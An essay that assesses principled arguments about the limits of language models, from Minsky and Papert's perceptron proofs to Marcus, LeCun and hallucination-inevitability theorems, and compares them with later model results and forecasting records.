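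*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) repeated the exercise in November with six models. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task, but two Claude models reached the level of a contractor when analysing a data centre. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 per cent, although they scored about the same on Epoch's index of benchmark results. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings.

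The standard is demanding, and a model that falls short of it may not have said anything false. But the results show that a model can do very well on problems with a clear test of success and still do mediocre work where success is a matter of judgement.

A reliable checker can turn a low success rate into reliable results. Suppose each attempt at a proof has a 1 per cent chance of being right. If the attempts are independent, the chance that 500 in a row all fail is 0.99^500, or about 0.7 per cent, so a checker will almost certainly find a correct one. This is the same formula LeCun used, but here the result favours the model. Without a checker, a user who picks one of the 500 at random will be wrong 99 per cent of the time. OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems to get its 372 October results, and nobody had to rely on its answers to the rest.

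A formal check isn't always necessary. Only 42 per cent of the October results came with a complete Lean proof. By 10 October, four days after the release, OpenAI had withdrawn three of the 372 results and repaired another 14, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research mathematics. This is good evidence that models can write long arguments that are mostly sound. But these arguments were proofs, which an expert can check by reading them closely.

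A mathematical problem also comes with clear definitions and accepted axioms. Elsewhere, a model has to get its premises from its training text, the prompt or a search. If a premise is false, such as that Prescott was born in Hull, valid reasoning can lead to a false conclusion. Neither longer reasoning nor a consistency check like that of Akyürek and colleagues can expose the mistake unless the model has learned something that conflicts with it.

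Many questions also have no answer key to train on, such as whether a policy will work or which of a report's findings matters most. Developers can ask people to rate the answers instead, but raters may reward an argument for being persuasive, just as they sometimes prefer flattery to accuracy. Developers can also have a model rate the answers, but this works only if the model's judgement is good. In Epoch's tests, models preferred their own output to better work by people.

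## How well arguments from principle forecast

Bender and Koller wrote about systems trained only to predict strings, and Browning and LeCun about systems trained on language alone. Developers also train today's leading models on images and human ratings, reward them for correct answers, and let them run code and search the web. Anyone defending the earlier claims can therefore set aside much of the recent evidence.

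### Which evidence comes from base models

The table sorts the evidence on five early claims by whether it comes from models trained only on next-token prediction.

| Claim | Next-token prediction only | Further training |
|---|---|---|
| Text alone teaches no meaning | A small model learned part of what Karel instructions do, and Llama-2 encoded where places are | Not needed to refute the claim |
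| A text predictor cannot be sensitive to truth | Probes separated simple true and false statements in OPT and Llama-2 | Not needed to refute the claim |
| Confidence is no guide to mistakes | Anthropic's base models were well calibrated on many tests | Calibration often got worse |
| No prompt can reliably get the truth | A careful prompt made GPT-3 more cautious but barely more informative | Claude 3.5 Sonnet probably came close to human performance on TruthfulQA |
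| A text predictor cannot work out consequences | PaLM solved 57 per cent of a set of school problems after seeing worked examples | Models proved results that nobody had proved before |

Evidence from base models alone is enough to refute the claims about meaning, truth and confidence. The claim about prompting has held up better, because most of the evidence against it comes from chatbots.

A critic can fairly reply that a successful system is different from the kind they criticized if they drew that line in advance, as Bender and Koller did when they exempted systems trained on reading-comprehension questions. The reply is weaker if the new ingredient is not the one the critic said was missing. Marcus thought GPT-2 lacked built-in frameworks for objects, space and causality. Training on human ratings doesn't supply those, so he can't use it to explain away a chatbot's success. He has a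 better case when the new ingredient is a proof checker or a calculator, because in June 2022 his *What does it mean when an AI fails?* exempted language models that developers had combined with symbolic systems.

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell points out in The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* (2026) that ChatGPT and similar programs "are not simply language models". A critic who excludes chatbots' successes for this reason can't cite their mistakes as confirmation.

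### "Just next-token predictors"

Many of the early arguments based claims about what a model can learn on what it is trained to do. Marcus and Davis, for example, concluded that GPT-3 learns only correlations between words.

Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024), in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, give two replies, one of which is that a thing's function can change. Play-Doh was originally a wallpaper cleaner, but it became a toy once its makers started adding colors and molds for children. WD-40 was designed to displace water. Many people use it as a lubricant, but its makers seem never to have changed the formula for that purpose, so on this view it is still a water displacer. Chatbots are like Play-Doh because developers train them further to answer questions and give advice.

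This helps the early critics as much as it hurts them, because it makes a chatbot a different kind of thing from a base model. The comparison to WD-40 would still apply to a base model used to answer questions.

The other reply covers base models too. Suppose one model has learned about baseball and another about baking. Both predict tokens, but that doesn't explain why the first can name pitchers from the 1970s but can't tell you how to whisk an egg. That depends on what each model has learned. Grzankowski and colleagues compare the view that models "just" predict tokens to the idea in biology that natural selection acts only on genes. Genes are what gets copied, but biologists also need to study whole organisms to explain which genes spread.

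They treat Shanahan as a leading proponent of the view that language models "just" predict the next token, but in the 2024 passage they quote, he wrote that next-token prediction "is sufficient for solving previously unseen reasoning problems". So someone can accept that description without concluding that it limits what models can do.

Marcus also inferred a system's abilities from its design. In 2019 he complained that deep learning has no direct way of handling compositionality, the way a phrase's meaning depends on its parts and how they are combined. But in his 2001 book *The Algebraic Mind*, he had argued that a network can manipulate symbols without appearing to, and that some existing networks did so without their designers noticing. On that view, the test is whether a network handles compositionality, directly or indirectly.

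GPT-2 wrote long, grammatical sentences with clauses inside clauses. Either it had some ability to handle structure, or that ability matters less for writing than Marcus thought. He could reply that compositionality is strictly about meaning, and that GPT-2 had only words. That may be true, but it would be an objection to training on text alone and not to deep learning in general, since other networks learn to match words with pictures.

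### Marcus, Alexander and the next model

A current failure shows a permanent limit only if it has a cause that further training can't remove. Marcus and Scott Alexander argued mainly about this in June 2022. On his blog, Astral Codex Ten, Alexander predicted that updates would quickly fix the flaws of DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator, because updates to GPT had fixed most of the flaws on Marcus's lists. He described a cycle in which a company releases a model and someone, usually Marcus, finds easy tasks that it fails and says they require true intelligence. A bigger model then does those tasks, and the critics find slightly harder ones.

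Marcus agreed that GPT-3 was better than GPT-2 and more likely to answer any given question correctly. But he saw "zero qualitative change", because the models still had no cognitive model of the world. He denied moving the goalposts, which he said were all in *Rebooting AI*, his 2019 book with Davis.

He also offered to bet that he and Davis would find "lots of examples" of failures in physical, temporal and causal reasoning within a day if OpenAI gave them unrestricted access to GPT-4 and it was basically the same design with more data.

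That bet would be very hard to lose. Suppose GPT-4 failed only 2 per cent of such questions and was asked 200. It would fail about four on average, and the chance of at least one failure would be 1 − 0.98^200, or about 98 per cent. A model that failed half the questions would fail about a hundred. Marcus would probably win in both cases, although one model would be far more useful than the other. We would have learned much more from a bet on the failure rate for questions chosen in advance.

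Marcus had the better evidence at first, since the retest he did with Davis was much larger than Alexander's and found little improvement. Alexander's extrapolation proved more accurate over the following years, as models came to handle most questions like those on the lists.

However, Marcus was right that strange failures would continue. Tenenbaum (2026), in *Language Is Not All You Need*, reports that in December 2025 GPT-5.2 got a perfect score on a very hard American high-school mathematics contest, but less than 75 per cent on a contest for third and fourth graders. This supports a forecast of unreliability, but gives much less support to the idea that language models have no model of the world, since a system could have a partial one and still fail in odd places.

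Marcus's next reply to Alexander, *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?*, was more cautious. He answered the title's question with "Probably so." Two years earlier, he had written that GPT-2's central fault "precludes" understanding.

### What Minsky and Papert proved

The most famous argument from principle about neural networks is much older. In *Perceptrons* (1969), Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert studied networks with a single trained layer. The simplest kind multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and switches on if the sum is greater than a threshold.

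Such a network can't compute "exactly one of these two inputs is on", known as exclusive or. With weights w₁ and w₂, it would need to meet four conditions:

- With neither input on, it stays off, so 0 ≤ t.
- With only the first on, it switches on, so w₁ > t.
- With only the second on, it switches on, so w₂ > t.
- With both on, it stays off, so w₁ + w₂ ≤ t.

The middle two conditions give w₁ + w₂ > 2t. Since t is at least 0, 2t is at least t, so w₁ + w₂ > t. This contradicts the last condition, so no amount of training can produce weights that meet all the conditions.

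Most of the book is about harder cases. In its perceptrons, fixed detectors fed the trained layer, and each detector was connected to some of the points in an image. Minsky and Papert proved that such a perceptron can tell whether the number of black points is odd only if at least one detector is connected to every point in the image.

One more layer solves the two-input problem. One middle unit switches on if at least one input is on, another switches on if both are, and the output switches on when the first unit is on and the second is off. Minsky and Papert knew that extra layers would help in principle, but their intuition was that studying such networks would be "sterile". They presented this as a judgement for others to confirm or reject.

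Many readers thought the book had shown that neural networks in general were a dead end. Researchers mostly turned to other methods in the 1970s, though historians disagree about how much the book had to do with it. In the 1980s, backpropagation, an efficient way of training several layers, became popular, and developers still use it to train language models. The theorems still hold, but the guess about deeper networks, which mattered more for the future of AI, was wrong.

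Marcus's *The Algebraic Mind* contains a sound argument of the same kind. When backpropagation adjusts the weight on an input, the change is proportional to that input's value. If the input is always 0 during training, its weight never changes, so the network learns nothing about it and can't extend a rule to it. The argument holds for networks with a separate weight for every input. Later designs, including those behind language models, reuse the same weights in many positions, so what they learn in one position carries over to others.

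### A proof that every model must make mistakes

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, prove a much more general result. They define hallucination as any failure to match a "ground truth", a rule that assigns one correct answer to every possible question. They show that for any list of models, there is a ground truth under which every model on the list answers at least one question incorrectly.

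The proof uses diagonalization, a method Georg Cantor invented to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. It starts with a table that has the models down the side and the questions along the top. Each correct answer is then chosen to contradict one of the models.

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | **yes** | no | no |
| Model B | yes | **yes** | no |
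| Model C | no | no | **no** |
| Chosen truth | no | no | yes |

Model A is wrong about question 1, model B about question 2 and model C about question 3. The table can go on forever, so it can include every model that runs within a given kind of time limit, at every stage of its training. If questions can have more than two answers, the correct answer to each question can also differ from the answers of all the models listed so far, which makes every model wrong about infinitely many questions.

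The theorem assumes very little about the models, so it is hard to avoid by redesigning them. But the correct answers in the proof are defined only to make the models wrong, and nobody asks these questions to learn the answers. The same proof would work for an aircraft's autopilot, since one can always define a "correct" response that differs from whatever the autopilot does.

Xu and colleagues concede that a model that never answers never hallucinates, and that their main theorem doesn't apply to a model that gets information about the truth from a database or another outside source. They also concede that their analysis doesn't explain errors on problems within a model's abilities. Giving Prescott's birthplace as Hull would be such an error.

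"Hallucination is Inevitable" presents it as a direct consequence of its theorem that models without outside aids such as databases or human control can't be used automatically for any safety-critical decision. That may be good advice, but the theorem doesn't support it. The theorem shows that a model will be wrong about something, but whether the model is safe depends on how often it is wrong about the questions it gets. LeCun's argument about compounding errors had a similar gap, because it treated any departure from a perfect text as fatal.

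*Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* accepts a slightly stronger version of the theorem and shows that the hallucination rate can still be as close to zero as one likes, because an infinite set of questions can have a tiny total probability. Suppose the chance that a question exceeds a given length halves with every ten extra words. About one question in a billion is then longer than 300 words. A model that gets all of those wrong and all others right is wrong about infinitely many questions, but almost no user will ever notice.

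In information theory, for example, Claude Shannon's results on reliable communication allow a small chance of error, and engineers build on them without trouble.

### A proof about learning from human behavior

Iris van Rooij and colleagues claimed in 2024 to have proved that building human-like AI by learning from data is intractable, meaning the computation needed grows too fast to be feasible. *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) sets out their argument and what Guerzhoy thinks is wrong with it.

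The learner gets examples of situations paired with what people did in them. It has to find a program, within a length limit, that does at least slightly better than chance at choosing a human-like response. This requirement is very weak, so a proof that no feasible method can meet it would be striking.

The proof starts from a problem that computer scientists already consider intractable. Someone supplies labelled examples and promises that either a short, efficient program predicts the labels perfectly or no short program does noticeably better than chance. The task is to say which. If a fast learner of the kind van Rooij and colleagues describe existed, one could solve this problem quickly by running the learner on the examples and checking whether its program beat chance. So no such learner can exist.

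Guerzhoy objects that the examples in the hard problem can come from almost any source, while examples of human behavior come from one particular, highly structured source. The rules of chess, for instance, limit what a player will do. A learner might work well on human behavior and fail on the strange examples the proof depends on. The proof shows that no method can learn everything, which was already well known.

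He also points out that the mathematics would be unchanged if "human behavior" in the proof were replaced with "the photographs in ImageNet", a standard collection that networks learned to classify in 2012. The argument would then "prove" that learning to classify those photographs is intractable. It would "prove" the same about learning to tell dark images from bright ones.

Van Rooij and colleagues consider only sources that a computer can sample from efficiently. But Guerzhoy notes that this still allows labels produced by cryptographic functions, which are designed to be impossible to predict. One could try to repair the proof by arguing that people sometimes compute such functions themselves, but they usually need pen and paper, and the task may become much easier if the training data include their working.

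Guerzhoy claims only that this proof doesn't rule out human-like AI, not that he has shown such AI is achievable. Language models also make it hard to believe that the result applies to real human behavior, because writing is human behavior and models predict what people will write next far better than chance.

Both proofs were still more useful than a vague claim that models lack something, because their assumptions were explicit enough for others to find the gap. The same is true of Kalai and Vempala's theorem on facts seen only once.

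### Successes that don't count

An argument can also survive because nothing that happens could count against it. Landgrebe and Smith (2026) come close to making such an argument in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, where they argue that artificial general intelligence is mathematically impossible because human intelligence comes from a complex system that no one can model adequately.

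Their formal argument depends on ergodicity. In an ergodic process, following one case for long enough gives the same average as looking at all possible cases. They give the example of a gamble where this fails. In each round, your money is multiplied by 1.5 or 0.6 with equal probability. The average wealth of all players grows by 5 per cent a round. But a player who wins once and loses once goes from £100 to £90, and over many rounds nearly everyone's money shrinks by about 5 per cent a round.

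They say that human life is non-ergodic too, so the situations in which a model is used will always differ from those it was trained on, and good results in training don't guarantee good results later. This is a real problem, but it falls well short of showing that good results later are impossible. People also face situations unlike those they learned from, and often cope.

Landgrebe and Smith set aside high benchmark scores partly because models may have already seen the questions. They cite OpenAI's decision in February 2026 to stop reporting results on SWE-bench Verified, a widely used programming test. OpenAI found that models from several companies could reproduce some of the reference solutions from memory. It also examined 138 problems that a strong model had often failed and found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent of them. But some of the tests rejected correct solutions, and flaws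 of that kind lower models' scores.

Contamination can't explain a model's proof of something nobody had proved before. But Landgrebe and Smith distinguish complex systems from "logic systems", which explicit equations can describe, and they could count mathematics as a logic system. They also accept that language models are useful partial models of complex systems, so they can call a model partial whatever it does next, without being refuted. They say that dialogue is one of the abilities machines can't reproduce. That claim could become a forecast if they said what a machine would have to do in a conversation to prove them wrong.

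### How other forecasters did

The early critics were not alone in expecting too little of language models. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) reported that only 17 per cent of language researchers surveyed agreed that scaling up existing methods could solve practically any important problem in their field this century. Respondents had expected 47 per cent to agree. About half thought that solving some important problems would require explicit linguistic structure, and about half thought it would require assumptions built in by experts.

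Respondents to this survey split 51 to 49 on whether a model trained only on text could understand language. (The figures here cover the 327 of 480 respondents who had recently published at least two papers in the field.) For models that also learn from images or other data, 67 per cent thought understanding was possible. Only 36 per cent thought text-only tests could measure understanding, even in principle, so some researchers must have believed that a model could learn to understand language from text but that no text-only test could show it. Nobody can score the answers about understanding as right or wrong, because the survey let each person define "understand".

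Forecasts with dates and numbers are easier to check. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of progress with what various groups had expected. The public and superforecasters, who have excellent records at predicting world events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and the heads of AI companies slightly overestimated it.

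Forecasters made their largest errors in mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers were asked when AI would solve an unsolved problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, and their median answer was about 2054. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. Todd had given this a 7 per cent chance of happening by the end of 2027. He had also predicted that models would score 32 per cent by the end of 2026 on FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems with checkable answers. They reached 94 per cent by September. Eric Schmidt, formerly Google's chief executive, was one of the few people to foresee this progress, but when he made his forecast in July 2025, Marcus called it "pure fantasy".

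Forecasting benchmark scores a year ahead seems to be much easier than forecasting when AI will do something for the first time. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecast of the FrontierMath score at the end of 2025 was 40 per cent, and the actual score was 40.7 per cent. Forecasts were too low by about 13 percentage points on a test of computer use and by 20 on Cybench, a cybersecurity test.

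Optimists have made bad forecasts too. In 2023, Mustafa Suleyman, who then ran the AI company Inflection, predicted that hallucinations would be largely eliminated by 2025. At the end of 2025, even the best models gave nearly as many wrong answers as right ones on Artificial Analysis's test of hard facts. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists other misses, including Geoffrey Hinton's forecast that AI would make radiologists obsolete by 2021 and Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Optimists often infer from a current success that a problem will be completely solved, which is as unsafe as inferring from a current failure that it never will be.

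### Which forecasts people remember

AI Forecast Ledger had marked only one of five settled forecasts correct by August 2026, but it aims to record the loudest forecasts. The annual State of AI Report gives a fuller record because it grades all of its own predictions. Of the 69 it made from 2018 to 2025, it counts 33 as right, 13 as partly right and 23 as wrong.

There is no complete list of arguments from principle. People remember the ones that failed, especially if the author was famous and very confident. The ones that were right soon stop looking like forecasts. Nobody celebrates Sobieszek and Price for saying that no prompt can bring out a fact the model never learned, and textbooks present the limits of single-layer networks as plain mathematics. We therefore can't use the failures described here to estimate what share of such arguments fail.

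These cases can still show how arguments fail and how people respond. In 2025, the forecaster Robert de Neufville thought language models might be the wrong tool for forecasting because they didn't seem able to produce insights near the frontier of human knowledge. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he says they clearly no longer have this limitation, since they now solve important open problems in mathematics. He knew when to change his mind because he had given a reason that events could contradict.

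### What the critics say in 2026

Mitchell's case in The Yale Review is mostly about reliability. She calls AI's abilities "jagged", meaning a system can do very well at one task and fail at a similar one. For example, researchers at Apple added irrelevant details to simple arithmetic problems. In one, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are smaller than average. The size of the kiwis doesn't affect the answer, 190, but the models did much worse on such problems than on the originals.

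She also warns that a system can be right for the wrong reasons. One network that seemed good at recognizing skin cancer had partly learned to detect rulers, which doctors often place beside growths that worry them. She thinks AI researchers should use the kind of careful control experiments that psychologists use with babies and animals. This is reasonable, and the better studies of truth directions and calibration already include such controls.

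Mitchell goes further when she says that models' errors show an "absence of grounded connection to truth or falsity". The probing experiments found some connection, at least for simple facts, though it may not be grounded in her sense, since she emphasizes having a body and acting in the world. She concludes more modestly that if language models have internal models of the world, those are not like ours. The evidence doesn't contradict this.

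LeCun still makes a claim about what is possible. "We're never going to get to human-level AI by just training on text," he says in an interview with Gamble in *AI for the Real World*. He calculates that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, or 58 million seconds. At about two million bytes per second from both eyes combined, the child has taken in about 10^14 bytes, roughly as much as all the text used to train a large model.

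The calculation shows that a child gets a lot of data from sight, but not that intelligence requires that data. Children born blind learn to speak and reason without it.

LeCun now makes an exception for coding and mathematics, where he thinks reasoning is mostly manipulating symbols. This is a considerable retreat from 2024, when he used models' failures at multiplication to argue that their whole design was doomed. The exception is also hard to reconcile with his claim that language models are "completely incapable" of predicting the consequences of their actions, because a programmer has to predict what each instruction will do. Even Jin and Rinard's small model partly tracked where its instructions would leave the robot.

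His argument is strongest for physical work, which text can only describe. He recently founded a company, AMI Labs, to build systems that learn to predict physical events in an abstract form, for use in robotics, factories and healthcare. The company gives him a commercial interest in being right, but it also provides a practical test of his view. If he is right, systems like his should come to control machinery more reliably than systems built around language models.

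Tenenbaum, a cognitive scientist at MIT, thinks that minds start with the ability to model the world and choose actions, and that language then makes this ability much more powerful. He would build AI in the same order, using language models to translate between ordinary language and programs that reason about probabilities. He doubts that scaling is the best route to human-like intelligence, but he doesn't say that anything is impossible, and he calls scaling "a bet worth pursuing, at least if you have a trillion dollars". He expects the systems scaling produces to stay brittle outside their training data and expensive to update, both of which can be measured.
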